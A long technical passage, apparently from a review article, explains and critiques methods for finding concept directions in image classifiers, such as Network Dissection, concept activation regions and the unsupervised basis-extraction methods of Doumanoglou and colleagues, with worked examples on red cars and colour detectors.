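All these methods depend on what annotators chose to label. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the annotators with a segmentation model, which labels each pixel with a concept from a list the user writes. The user can supply several lists, such as one for objects and one for colours, and each pixel gets one label from each. This is like using two softmaxes for the red car door, one per exclusive group. The user again has to know the groups in advance. If "road" isn't on the object list, a road pixel still gets the name of some other object.

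They tested this on 512 units of a ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges. For the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones. For the lowest range, the averages were 0.212 and 0.219, so the two sources of labels work about equally well. A formula that is true of every pixel has an IoU equal to the share of pixels in the range, and the lowest range probably contains the most pixels. Its higher scores therefore don't mean that weak activations are easier to interpret.

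### Early and late layers

The kinds of concepts that units detect depend on the layer and on the training task. Bau and colleagues found that colour and texture detectors dominate in the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet, while more object and part detectors appear in the fifth, which is the last. A network trained to add colour to greyscale images had almost no colour units, presumably because its input contained no colour.

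Fong and Vedaldi's results suggest that late layers spread information about the colour of objects over many units rather than losing it. They trained detectors on different numbers of filters from the last layer of AlexNet. Marking parts and materials worked best with 8 filters and objects with 16, but colours needed 128 of the 256. Even in earlier layers, combining filters improved the detection of some colours by a factor of up to four. A late layer may therefore contain a direction for red even though no unit has that name. Accuracy rose with depth for most kinds of concepts but not for colours, so later layers may still lose some colour information.

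Linear detectors may also work less well in some layers than in others. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, argue that features in early layers are often too simple for a flat boundary to separate a concept, while later layers mix concepts to form more complex ones. They therefore use a copy of all the layers after the one under study as the concept detector. To find "red" in a network that reads coloured digits, for example, they retrain this copy to distinguish red digits from those in other colours.

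If even this detector fails, they conclude that the network cannot use the concept from that layer onward, because the network has no more computing power than the detector. Success is harder to interpret because the retrained layers may compute the concept from simpler information in a way the original network never did. This risk is smaller with a linear detector.

### Concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate

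Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give an example in which a network separates its classes perfectly but no linear detector can find a concept that they share. The classes are tiger, zebra, lion and cow, and the concept is stripes. Suppose that their embeddings are at the corners of a square:

| | Embedding | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
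| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so each class is easy to detect. But the midpoint between tiger and zebra is (0, 0), and so is the midpoint between lion and cow. The two striped animals therefore have the same average score as the two plain ones for any direction w, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one. Their detector compares an embedding with the positive and negative examples around it and returns yes if the positives are denser there. A concept can therefore consist of several separate clusters, such as one for tigers and one for zebras.

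The arrangement in the example requires the four averages to lie in one plane, with tiger and zebra at opposite corners, which is less likely in a large layer than it looks. If neural collapse has arranged the classes in a simplex, a flat boundary can separate any set of classes from the rest. Stripes are also separable if each embedding is the sum of one part for the kind of animal and another for the stripes, because tiger and zebra are then at adjacent corners of a parallelogram.

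However, Crabbé and van der Schaar found in experiments that curved detectors were substantially more accurate than flat ones on new examples, especially in the last layers. They trained both types on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, using handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. They think the difference was smaller in early layers partly because those layers have more dimensions, which makes a flat boundary easier to find.

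They also tested whether the detectors show which concepts belong to which class. For each pair of a class and a concept, they compared a score with the true proportion of the class's examples that have the concept, and computed the correlation over all pairs:

| Data | Curved detectors | CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

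This comparison overstates the weakness of flat boundaries, because the two scores measure different things. The score for curved detectors is the share of a class's examples inside the concept's region, which estimates the true proportion. The score for CAVs is the share of examples for which a small step along the CAV would raise the probability of the class. A network could recognise crows without using wing colour, and a CAV score that correctly reflected this would still count against the method. A fairer comparison would count the examples on the positive side of each flat boundary.

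Linear detectors also did well in one of the paper's own experiments, on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. They recognised each of the five standard cancer grades with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, although the network had never received the grades as input. The grades form an ordered, exclusive group. A threshold cannot isolate the middle values on a line, so the network must spread the grades over more than one dimension.

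A curved detector has no single direction, so there is no angle to compare with 90 degrees. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead measure how much the regions of two concepts overlap, which is closer to the original question of whether both detectors return yes. They also score how much each pixel matters for each concept. For birds with striped backs and birds with solid backs, which are exclusive concepts, the pixel scores have a correlation of −0.86. Both detectors rely on the bird's back, but evidence for one pattern is evidence against the other.

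## Finding detectors without labels by demanding few positive answers

The methods in the previous section need people to label pixels, and they can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction, which Doumanoglou and colleagues published in 2023, uses unlabelled pictures to search for detectors. Most concepts are absent from any given patch, so only a few detectors in a good set should return yes there. The method rotates the layer's coordinates until this is true, and uses annotations only afterwards, to name and score the detectors.

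### The search step by step

1. Run the pictures through the network and record the patch embeddings in its last convolutional layer.
2. Start with one detector per unit, so that the D directions are the layer's own coordinates.
3. Project every embedding onto every direction, then rescale each detector's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. Turn each rescaled score z into a soft answer y = σ((z − b)/M), where σ is the sigmoid. The threshold b and the width M are the same for all detectors.
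5. Compute four losses from the answers and adjust the directions, b and M to reduce them. The directions stay perpendicular and of length 1 throughout, because of the case for perpendicular directions described earlier.
6. After 300 passes through the data, undo the rescaling, which gives each detector its own threshold.

The shared threshold also limits how many patches a detector can return yes on. In any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + b²) of them can lie b or more standard deviations above the mean, so if b ends up at 3, no detector can return yes on more than 10 percent of patches. Cars are rare enough to fit within this limit, but a common colour may be too widespread for one detector to cover.

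### Four losses and the failures they prevent

For one patch, let yᵢ be the answer of detector i and let qᵢ = yᵢ / (sum of all yⱼ) be its share of the total. The method minimises a weighted sum of these losses:

| Loss | Formula | Weight | Failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | average over patches of −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ | 2 | many detectors respond to the same patch |
| Maximum activation | average over patches of −Σ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ | 5 | no detector gives a clear yes |
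| Inactive classifier | average over detectors of max(0, ν − mean of yᵢ^γ)/ν | 5 | a few detectors take all the patches |
| Maximum margin | 1/M | 0.5 | boundaries run right next to the embeddings |

The sparsity loss is the entropy of the shares, measured in bits. It depends only on proportions, so it does not distinguish a clear yes from a faint one. If all the answers for a patch fall to 35 percent of their original values, possibly no detector still exceeds one half, yet the entropy stays the same. The maximum activation loss rises by 1.5 bits.

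Both of these losses would be close to zero if one detector were positive for every patch and the others for none. The inactive-classifier loss therefore sets a minimum share of patches, ν, for each detector. In the simplest version, ν is τ/D, where D is the number of detectors and τ is a setting such as 0.7, so each of 512 detectors has to be positive for about 0.14 percent of patches. Outputs are raised to the power γ, set to 2.5, so an output of 0.5 counts as only 0.18. This makes it harder for a detector to reach the minimum share with intermediate outputs.

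The maximum margin loss discourages another shortcut, which is to make M tiny. The sigmoid then becomes nearly a step function, and even embeddings very close to the boundary get answers near 0 or 1. The penalty of 1/M grows as M shrinks, which steers the search toward directions that separate the yes and no patches well.

### What a second yes costs

Suppose that a patch shows a red car and only the car detector returns yes, with y = 1. Its share is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If the car and red detectors both return 1, the shares are one half each, and the entropy is

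−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

In general, k equally strong positive answers have an entropy of log₂ k bits, so the correct description of the red car has a higher loss than an incomplete one. The entropy also doesn't distinguish exclusive concepts from overlapping ones, since it is 1 bit whether the positive answers are for car and plane or for car and red.

In practice, the pressure towards a single yes is weaker than this suggests. If all 512 detectors give the same answer, the entropy is 9 bits, and narrowing this to two equal yeses reduces it to 1 bit. Many weak answers raise the entropy more than a second firm yes does. A patch with one yes and 511 answers of 0.01 has an entropy of 8.2 bits, because the small answers add up to more than the large one.

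The maximum activation loss even protects a second yes that is already firm. If the car detector returns 1 and all others except red return 0, the weighted sum of the first two losses depends on the red answer as follows:

| Red answer | Entropy | Maximum activation | 2 × entropy + 5 × maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 3.5 |
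| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The lowest value is at 0, but there is a second low point at 1, with a hump in between. For this patch alone, gradient descent would keep the red detector's output near 1 if it started there, but would push a less certain output towards 0.

### Merged detectors and missing colours

One can avoid the cost of the second yes by choosing different detectors. What follows is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Take the concepts car, plane, red and white, give them four perpendicular writing directions, and let all four pairs of object and colour be equally common. Each embedding is the sum of an object direction and a colour direction. The obvious basis has one detector per concept. But the directions car + red, plane + white, car − red and plane − white are also perpendicular to each other, and each of them responds most strongly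 to a single pair. These are the rescaled scores for both bases:

| Patch | car | plane | red | white | car + red | plane + white | car − red | plane − white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| white plane | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| white car | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| red plane | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

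With a threshold between 0 and 1.41, every patch gets exactly one positive answer from the second basis and two from the first. The margin loss penalises the second basis for its narrower gap between positive and negative answers, but its total loss is still lower. With the published weights, τ = 0.7 and the best b and M for each basis, the total loss is about 3.8 for the pairs and 4.7 for the single concepts. The search would therefore select a "red car" detector.

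A real layer is less able to give each pair its own detector. ResNet-18 has 512 directions, fewer than the 1,100 pairs in the earlier example of objects and colours, so at most the common pairs could each have one.

The other way to avoid a second yes is to have no colour detectors. Suppose that red is true of 5 percent of patches and an object detector already gives a yes on all of them. A correct red detector would then add 1 bit of entropy on each of these patches. If its direction turned towards patches where no detector responds yet, it could meet its minimum share without adding any entropy. A rotation preserves all the information in the embeddings, so the colour would still be there, but spread over many coordinates, with no detector for it.

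The first of these concerns resembles sparse autoencoders' tendency to learn combined units, which also appears with trained language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions that autoencoders had learned from such models. Many units split into simpler parts. For example, a unit for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

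Peng and colleagues reduced one such problem by allowing more active units, but this doesn't always help. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an autoencoder with too many active units per input also finds solutions that mix concepts. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalizes units that can be broken down into others. In tests on the language model GPT-2 large, units occurred together less often as the penalty's weight increased, while the same design without the penalty didn't systematically reduce how often they did.

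An autoencoder has to reconstruct the embedding, so its reconstruction error would be higher if it encoded no information about colour. Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction has no reconstruction term, so its objective doesn't penalise a set of detectors that leaves out colour.

Doumanoglou and colleagues describe their aim more loosely than their formula defines it. In 2023, they wrote that only a portion of the detectors should respond to each patch. In *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024) say that a patch has "just one (or just a few)" of the many possible labels. Two positive answers for a red car fit this description, but entropy is lowest when there is only one. Their 2025 successor method still penalises entropy but no longer requires perpendicular directions. On ResNet-18, they counted about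 1.3 positive answers per patch, which is closer to the formula than to the wording.

### Why not one sum per group?

Computing the shares qᵢ separately for objects and for colours would remove the penalty on overlapping concepts. The red car would then have one yes in each group and a total entropy of 0 bits, while yeses for both car and plane would still give an entropy of 1 bit. Separating the groups is the same remedy as using two softmaxes for the car door.

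Grouping the detectors is difficult because they have no names during the search, so nobody can say which of them belong together. An analyst could reserve, say, 400 detectors for one group and 11 for another, but nothing would make the first group learn objects and the second colours. Both groups could also learn about cars, since detectors in different groups would no longer compete. For a patch with none of the listed colours, every detector in the colour group should answer no, but the maximum activation loss discourages this. The method of Stein and colleagues searches for one exclusive group at a time, but the analyst has to choose the number of groups and their sizes.

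*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) uses the words "exclusive" and "group" in a different sense. It divides each picture into regions and treats the patches of a region as a group. One penalty makes the regions compete for each unit, so that a unit specialises in only a few regions, and a second makes a unit respond evenly within a region. These groups consist of patches, so they don't provide the missing information about which concepts exclude each other.

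### Two scores for a basis

To evaluate the detectors, Doumanoglou and colleagues name them with Network Dissection and compute two scores from the detectors' IoUs on separate pictures. S1 counts the detectors whose IoU is at least ξ, and S2 counts the different names among those detectors. They integrate both scores over ξ from 0 to 1 so that the results don't depend on a single cutoff.

A detector with an IoU of 0.3 counts for all ξ up to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the integral S1. S1 is therefore the sum of all the detectors' IoUs, while S2 is the sum of the best IoU for each name. If two detectors named "car" have IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2 and one named "red" has 0.1, S1 is 0.6 and S2 is 0.4. The scores are equal only if no two detectors with IoUs above zero have the same name.

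Repeated names can arise in different ways, which affect the scores differently:

| Detectors named "car" | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| one that marks all car pixels and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| ten identical copies of it | 10 | 1 |
| ten that each mark a different tenth of the car pixels | 1 | 0.1 |

The search discourages copies, because ten positive answers on the same patch give an entropy of 3.3 bits and perpendicular directions cannot be identical. It does not discourage splitting the car concept into fragments, because each car patch then gets only one positive answer and has an entropy of 0. Ten fragments also meet the minimum share for ten detectors, which a single car detector cannot do.

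Sparse autoencoders for vision models have a similar problem. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes it to training that treats every patch as independent of its neighbours, although objects and textures extend over many adjacent patches. The resulting units respond to some parts of a concept and miss others. An autoencoder that accounts for neighbouring patches recovered the true concepts in synthetic data more reliably and found units in DINOv2 that matched human concepts better. The losses of Doumanoglou and colleagues also treat patches one at a time, so this may explain some of their repeated names.

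### Results on four networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on two scene classifiers, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two object classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They used pictures from Broden to search for the bases and compared each one with the network's individual units.

The inactive-classifier loss was essential. Without it, S1 was well below the score of the individual units in both networks tested, ResNet-18 and VGG16, while S2 was slightly above it for ResNet-18 and below it for VGG16. These results are consistent with silent detectors, which the loss is meant to prevent and which add nothing to either score. With the loss, S1 was well above the units' score for every τ from 0.3 to 0.9. S2 improved clearly for ResNet-18 but stayed about the same for VGG16. Changing the margin weight made little difference in runs without the loss, and giving detectors different minimum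 shares made little difference in runs with it. The detectors for AlexNet and GoogLeNet also scored better than those networks' individual units.

Part of the improvement may come from the thresholds, which were learned for the new detectors. The individual units instead used Network Dissection's fixed firing rate, which limits their IoU with common concepts. Learned thresholds are not sufficient on their own, though, because the runs without the inactive-classifier loss also had them.

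Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their 512 unsupervised detectors with the 660 supervised ones whose angles they measured, using only object and part names. The unsupervised detectors had a higher S1, meaning that more of them matched some concept well. But they had a lower S2, meaning that together they covered fewer concepts. The difference in S2 was larger for ResNet-18.

Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that supervised training is limited because it assumes each concept has a single direction. If cars seen from the front and from the side lie in different directions, an unsupervised search can use a separate detector for each view. They acknowledge that every extra direction for one concept leaves fewer for the others.

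The high S1 also has a less favourable explanation. Each unsupervised detector gets whichever name fits it best, so hundreds of them can be named after large, easy concepts such as sky or wall. A supervised detector for "doorknob" has to be scored on doorknobs, however small and rare they are. In VGG16, even the individual units had a higher S1 than the supervised detectors, though nobody had optimised those units to match concepts. S1 is therefore weak evidence about whether labels help. S2 is more informative, although the supervised basis also had 148 more directions that could be given names.

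### Adding the classifier's predictions

The 2023 method looks only at how embeddings are distributed, so it can find directions that the network never uses. In 2024, Doumanoglou and colleagues added a fifth loss that takes the network's predictions into account. If a network recognises a park by its people, trees and benches, then removing these concepts from the embeddings should make it unsure of its answer. The loss tests this as follows:

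1. For each patch and each detector, compute the distance past the threshold, dᵢ = wᵢ · x − bᵢ.
2. Where dᵢ is positive, subtract dᵢwᵢ from the embedding, which moves it back to that detector's boundary. Because the directions are perpendicular, this doesn't change the other detectors' scores. (A sigmoid makes the switch between positive and negative distances gradual.)
3. Pass the changed embeddings through the rest of the network.
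4. Compute the entropy of the predicted class probabilities and use its negative as the loss, so that the search favours directions whose removal leaves the network as uncertain as possible.

The extension also drops the option of different minimum shares, which had made little difference. These are the scores for three networks:

| | Units, S1 | 2023 method, S1 | 2024 method, S1 | Units, S2 | 2023 method, S2 | 2024 method, S2 |
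|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.52 | 60.93 | 69.43 | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 |
| VGG16 | 34.72 | 47.58 | 48.96 | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.82 | 124.73 | 131.73 | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 |

The largest gain over the earlier method is for ResNet-50, where S2 rose by 46 percent. This result is also the most convincing. Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden's labels to tune the loss weights for ResNet-18 and VGG16, but for ResNet-50 they reused the ResNet-18 settings, as someone without labels would have to do.

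The absolute values are modest. ResNet-50 has 2,048 detectors, so an S1 of 131.73 works out to an average IoU of 0.064, up from 0.044 for the units. Most of S1 also comes from repeated names, since S2 is only a fifth as large.

A third score in the 2024 paper penalizes overlap between concepts. It compares each detector's IoU for every concept with a target of 1 for the concept the detector is named after and 0 for all others, and takes the root of the mean squared difference. In the earlier example with 1,000 car pixels, 800 red pixels and 200 that are both, a perfect car detector has an IoU of 0.125 with red, which counts as an impurity. The score improved in all three networks, by 0.3 to 1.8 percent. But the score has little room to vary. With the 1,197 concepts in Broden, detectors that matched nothing would score 0.029, and the three bases for ResNet-18 scored between 0.0256 and 0.0272.

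The numbers of named detectors in ResNet-50 show what the new loss changed. The network was trained to recognise actions in short videos, and the annotations for this test included actions. Each cell gives the number of detectors with a name from the category, followed by the number of different names:

| | Objects | Textures | Colours | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 295 / 35 | 357 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 336 / 86 |
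| 2023 method | 289 / 39 | 665 / 39 | 99 / 3 | 140 / 73 |
| 2024 method | 403 / 44 | 37 / 25 | 1 / 1 | 1,082 / 120 |

The 99 colour detectors of the 2023 method are evidence against the entropy term always removing colour. But they cover only three colours, so at least one colour must have 33 or more detectors. To be named after a colour, a detector needs an IoU above 0.04, which means it must respond to more than 4 percent of that colour's pixels. Since 33 × 4 percent is 132 percent, some of these detectors must overlap. Some patches of this colour therefore activate more than one detector for the same concept, which is the redundancy that the sparsity loss was supposed to prevent.

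With the 2024 method, almost all colour names disappeared and most detectors were named after actions. An action classifier may not need colour much. If removing the action and object concepts already makes its predictions uncertain, keeping a separate direction for red would not lower the new loss. If the network relied on red, its predictions would stay confident until some detector also covered that colour.

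The naming rule may also hide some colour detectors. A detector can be named after a colour that covers 9 percent of pixels, the average in Broden, only if the detector responds to at least 0.36 percent of pixels. That is eight times the minimum share in the 2024 basis for ResNet-50. A detector for red car doors would respond to far fewer pixels and could not be named "red", even if all those pixels were red.

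## Separate directions for writing and reading a concept

Doumanoglou and colleagues kept all detectors perpendicular in their 2023 search because they gave each concept a single direction. With separate directions for writing and reading, the detectors can be at many angles to one another without interfering. Their later method, Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs, therefore drops the constraint and searches for both directions of every concept, again without labels. They released it in 2025 and published a revised version in 2026.

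An analyst needs the writing direction to edit an embedding. Subtracting along red's writing direction removes red without changing the scores of well-placed detectors for other concepts, whereas subtracting along its reading direction can also change those scores.

### Signals, distractors and a constant

The method assumes that every patch embedding has the form

x = (sum of αᵢsᵢ over all concepts i) + (sum of βₖdₖ over all distractors k) + c.

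Here sᵢ is the writing direction of concept i, and the signal value αᵢ is the concept's strength in the patch. The distractors dₖ are directions along which embeddings vary for reasons unrelated to any concept, and c is the same for all patches. If wᵢ is perpendicular to the distractors and to the other concepts' writing directions, and wᵢ · sᵢ = 1, then wᵢ · x equals αᵢ plus a constant.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) gives a simpler version with one signal and one distractor. In this example, the distractor largely determines the weights of a trained linear model, so a classifier's weights may not reliably show how a network writes a concept.

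If the signal values are known, the writing direction follows from a covariance:

ŝᵢ = cov(x, αᵢ) / var(αᵢ).

Each entry of ŝᵢ is the slope of the line that best predicts one of the embedding's D numbers from αᵢ. If yes/no labels replace αᵢ, ŝᵢ points from the average embedding without the concept to the average embedding with it.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared this label version with ordinary CAVs. They inserted concepts into pictures, for example by brightening X-rays of hands, and took the true direction from pairs of pictures with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the covariance formula came closer to the true direction, while the classifier weights separated the two sets of pictures better.

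Pahde and colleagues count the signals of other concepts as part of the distractor. This causes no problems if those concepts are uncorrelated with the one being studied, but concepts in an exclusive group are correlated by definition.

### How exclusive concepts bias the estimate

Putting the model into the covariance formula shows the size of the problem. If the distractors are independent of the concepts, they drop out, and

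ŝᵢ = sᵢ + (sum of rᵢⱼsⱼ over all other concepts j), where rᵢⱼ = cov(αᵢ, αⱼ) / var(αᵢ).

Suppose half the patches show a car and the other half a tree, with a strength of 1 for the concept that is present and 0 for the other. Whenever the strength of car rises by 1, the strength of tree falls by 1, so r is −1 and the estimated direction for car is the car direction minus the tree direction. Moving an embedding along this estimated direction would add a car and remove a tree.

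Doumanoglou and colleagues remove this bias by computing the covariance and variance only over patches where the car detector returns yes. Tree is absent from these patches, so the trade-off between the two concepts disappears. They then assume that the remaining variation in the two strengths is independent. Under that assumption, r is zero and the formula returns only the car direction.

The fix works only if a concept's strength varies among the patches that contain it. If every car patch had a car strength of exactly 1, the variance among them would be zero and the formula would be undefined. The estimate therefore depends entirely on why some car patches contain "more car" than others.

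### When most cars are red

Car and red belong to different exclusive groups. The paper treats such pairs as unproblematic if the groups are independent, but in photographs they often aren't. Suppose 10 percent of patches show a car, 80 percent of these are red, and 5 percent of the other patches are red. If each concept has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, the formula applied to all patches gives r = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the two writing directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the estimated writing direction for car is car + 0.75 red, which is 37 degrees from the true one.

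Restricting the calculation to car patches can remove this bias too. It doesn't matter that most cars are red, provided that the strongly car-like patches are red no more often than the weakly car-like ones. These three cases all have 80 percent red cars:

| Why car strength varies among car patches | Estimated writing direction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| for reasons unrelated to colour | car | 0° |
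| red cars score 0.5 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each colour | car + 0.28 red | 15° |
| the car fills more of some patches than of others | car + 0.80 red | 39° |

In the last case, if nothing red is behind the car, a patch half filled by a red car has half the car strength and half the redness of a fully filled one. The two therefore rise together, and the restriction doesn't help. Such patches are probably common, because a late layer's grid is coarse. They also bring back the bias between exclusive concepts, because where a car stands in front of a tree, a patch with more car has less tree.

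The independence assumption can therefore hold despite a strong overall correlation between car and red, but it can fail at the edges of objects even for concepts that are unrelated in the world.

### The remaining losses

An unlabelled search has no known signal values, so the formula uses each detector's own score w · x instead. If the detector is imperfect, the writing direction will be wrong too. For example, if the car score is αcar + 0.3αred, and the two strengths are independent with equal variance, the formula returns a multiple of car + 0.3 red, where car and red are the writing directions of the two concepts.

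An orthogonality loss counters this by pushing each reading direction towards 90 degrees from the other concepts' estimated writing directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the same condition for making a classifier ignore an unwanted concept. The classifier's weights must be perpendicular to the concept's writing direction, and making them perpendicular to its reading direction isn't enough. The loss only covers concepts in the set, so if there is no detector for red, it doesn't train the car detector to ignore red.

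Most of the other losses, including a penalty on the entropy of the detectors' outputs, come from the 2023 method. The entropy penalty now puts more emphasis on difficult patches. A new loss penalises detectors that respond to too many patches. Most of the losses have target values, and the search minimises the rest subject to those targets, so the loss weights require less tuning.

The last loss connects the detectors to the network's predictions. It moves each patch embedding towards a point where every detector is exactly on its threshold, and favours directions for which the network's prediction becomes uncertain there. The 2024 method moved embeddings only to cancel the detectors' positive outputs. The new method also cancels confident negative outputs, since the absence of a train can be evidence for a baseball field.

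EDDP-U moves each embedding by the shortest route towards where the detectors' boundaries meet, while EDDP-C moves it only along the estimated writing directions and also uses the orthogonality loss. In a layer with 512 dimensions, the boundaries of 512 linearly independent detectors meet at only one point, so every patch moves towards the same embedding, whatever the patch shows. Car, plane and sky are all borderline at that point. Real patches rarely produce such an embedding, so an uncertain prediction there is weak evidence about ordinary pictures. In practice the search moves embeddings only 10 to 50 percent of the way, which keeps them closer to real ones.

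The loss favours directions that affect predictions. Without the loss, 370 writing directions in ResNet-50 with 1,792 detectors had a significant effect on at least one class, compared with 1,353 for EDDP-C.

### Tests with known directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues ran a synthetic test with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions, using writing directions that were not perpendicular. Each image had two patches, each patch showed exactly one concept, and the pair of concepts determined the image's class. Signal values were between 2.75 and 5 for the concept that was present and between 0 and 2.25 for the others.

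With these settings, each r is about −0.40 when the formula uses all patches, so the estimates should be 38 or 39 degrees from the true directions, even if the signal values are known perfectly. When the formula used only the patches with the concept, the estimates aligned perfectly with the true directions, as the argument implies for independent strengths.

The full unlabelled search also recovered the writing directions. With the averages subtracted, the detectors' scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.06 relative to the true signal values, which have a standard deviation of about 1.45. Without the orthogonality loss, the error was 0.31. The detectors found the correct groups of patches even without the loss, so correct yes/no answers don't guarantee that the strengths or the writing directions are right.

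Every patch in this test has one concept, which is the case the sparsity loss favours. A version in which each patch has two true concepts, an object and a colour, would be harder and closer to the red car example.

The true writing directions in a real network are unknown, so the researchers compared their estimates with "dreaming" directions. To find these, they started from pictures that contained a concept and raised the detector's score with Deep Dream, a technique that edits a picture step by step to increase a chosen activation. They then fitted a line through the patches' embeddings as they changed. For about 90 percent of the direction pairs tested in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, another image classifier, the cosine between this line and the estimated writing direction was above 0.7. Estimates from all patches agreed visibly less well than estimates from only the patches with the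 concept.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but it allows an error of 45 degrees. The estimate car + 0.80 red would pass, since its cosine with car is 0.78. The dreaming direction could also share the error. If a detector responds to both car and red, Deep Dream can raise the detector's score by making the car redder.

An experiment with chess pieces is closer to the problem of red cars. The researchers put the watermark "rook" on half of the training pictures of rooks and on no pictures of other pieces. The trained network classified every watermarked test picture as a rook, which gave an accuracy of 34 percent. One of six detectors found the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. Subtracting this detector's writing direction wherever the detector responded raised the accuracy to 65 percent, while subtracting its reading direction did not improve it.

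The watermark appeared only with rooks, so its estimated direction could easily have included features of the rook itself. If it did, the correction would have made rooks harder to recognise. Accuracy on rooks without the watermark fell from 92 to 82 percent, but the test set had only about 22 rooks, so the drop amounts to two pictures.

Edits also have to keep exclusive concepts from overlapping. To turn a building into an airplane in the embeddings of a driveway picture, the researchers first removed the building and then added the airplane. Adding the airplane alone would have left patches that represented both. The full edit changed the network's prediction from "driveway" to "runway".

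### Coverage and redundancy in ResNet-18

The table shows results for ResNet-18, with 512 directions in all rows except the last. Coverage is the share of patches that at least one detector marks as positive, which the paper counts as explained. Redundancy is the average number of detectors that mark a patch as positive, and the paper treats lower values as better. Precision is the share of a detector's positive patches that match the concept it is named after, and recall is the share of that concept's patches that it finds. The "chance" column gives the coverage expected if the same number of positives fell on patches independently, about 1 − exp(−redundancy).

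| | Coverage | Chance | Redundancy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 49% | 83% | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 77% | over 99% | 10.05 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| EDDP-U | 86% | 72% | 1.28 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| EDDP-C | 86% | 72% | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Supervised detectors | 95% | 95% | 3.08 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Redundancy alone is a poor measure of how detectors interact, because it equals the number of detectors multiplied by the average share of patches on which each one responds. For single neurons, the researchers set that share in advance at about 0.5 percent. In Inception-v3, a classifier whose last layer has 2,048 units, this gives an expected 10.24 positive responses per patch, close to the measured 10.29. PCA's high redundancy in ResNet-18 also results from its threshold, which lets each direction respond to about 2 percent of patches.

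Comparing coverage with the level expected by chance is more informative. The neurons' positives tend to fall on the same patches, leaving half of the patches without any. The new detectors' positives tend to fall on different patches, as expected of mostly exclusive detectors. But the search directly rewards this separation, so it isn't evidence that the concepts themselves are exclusive.

Dropping the perpendicular constraint made the detectors more selective, but they missed more. In a comparison with 448 detectors, no link to the predictions and otherwise the same losses, allowing free angles reduced positive answers per patch from 2.25 to 1.09. Precision rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while recall fell from 0.30 to 0.18. Free angles alone did not give better concepts, as the variety score S2 fell from 26.4 to 19.1. It rose to 29.0 only after the researchers added the modified sparsity loss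 and the limit on detector size.

### Where are the colours?

None of ResNet-18's 512 neurons is labelled with a colour, and neither is any PCA direction. The new method finds two colours when it uses 384 or 448 detectors. With 512 detectors, it finds one colour, 66 objects and 165 scenes.

The layer may have discarded colour, since a scene classifier can recognise a kitchen without knowing the colour of its cupboards. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, counted 36 colour units among the 57 interpretable units in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, but 12 among 194 in the fifth. The 2023 search also found three colours in ResNet-50's last layer, so a late layer can retain some colour information.

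The sparsity loss may suppress colours because a red detector fires on patches where an object detector already fires. The limit on detector size also works against colours. For ResNet-18, this penalty begins at 50,000 patches, or roughly 2 percent of those in Broden, while a colour covers 9 percent of pixels on average. A detector within the limit could therefore detect at most about a quarter of an average colour's patches.

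The naming rule may also miss colour detectors that exist. With 1.28 positive answers per patch spread over 512 detectors, the average detector responds to 0.25 percent of patches, less than the 0.36 percent needed to be named after a colour of average coverage. Each neuron responds to a fixed 0.5 percent of patches, only slightly above that minimum, so it is unsurprising that no neurons were named after colours. The rule doesn't explain why no PCA directions were, since they respond to enough patches to reach an IoU of about 0.2 with a colour of average coverage. But PCA picks directions by variance, and colour may not be among the largest sources of variation in a scene classifier.

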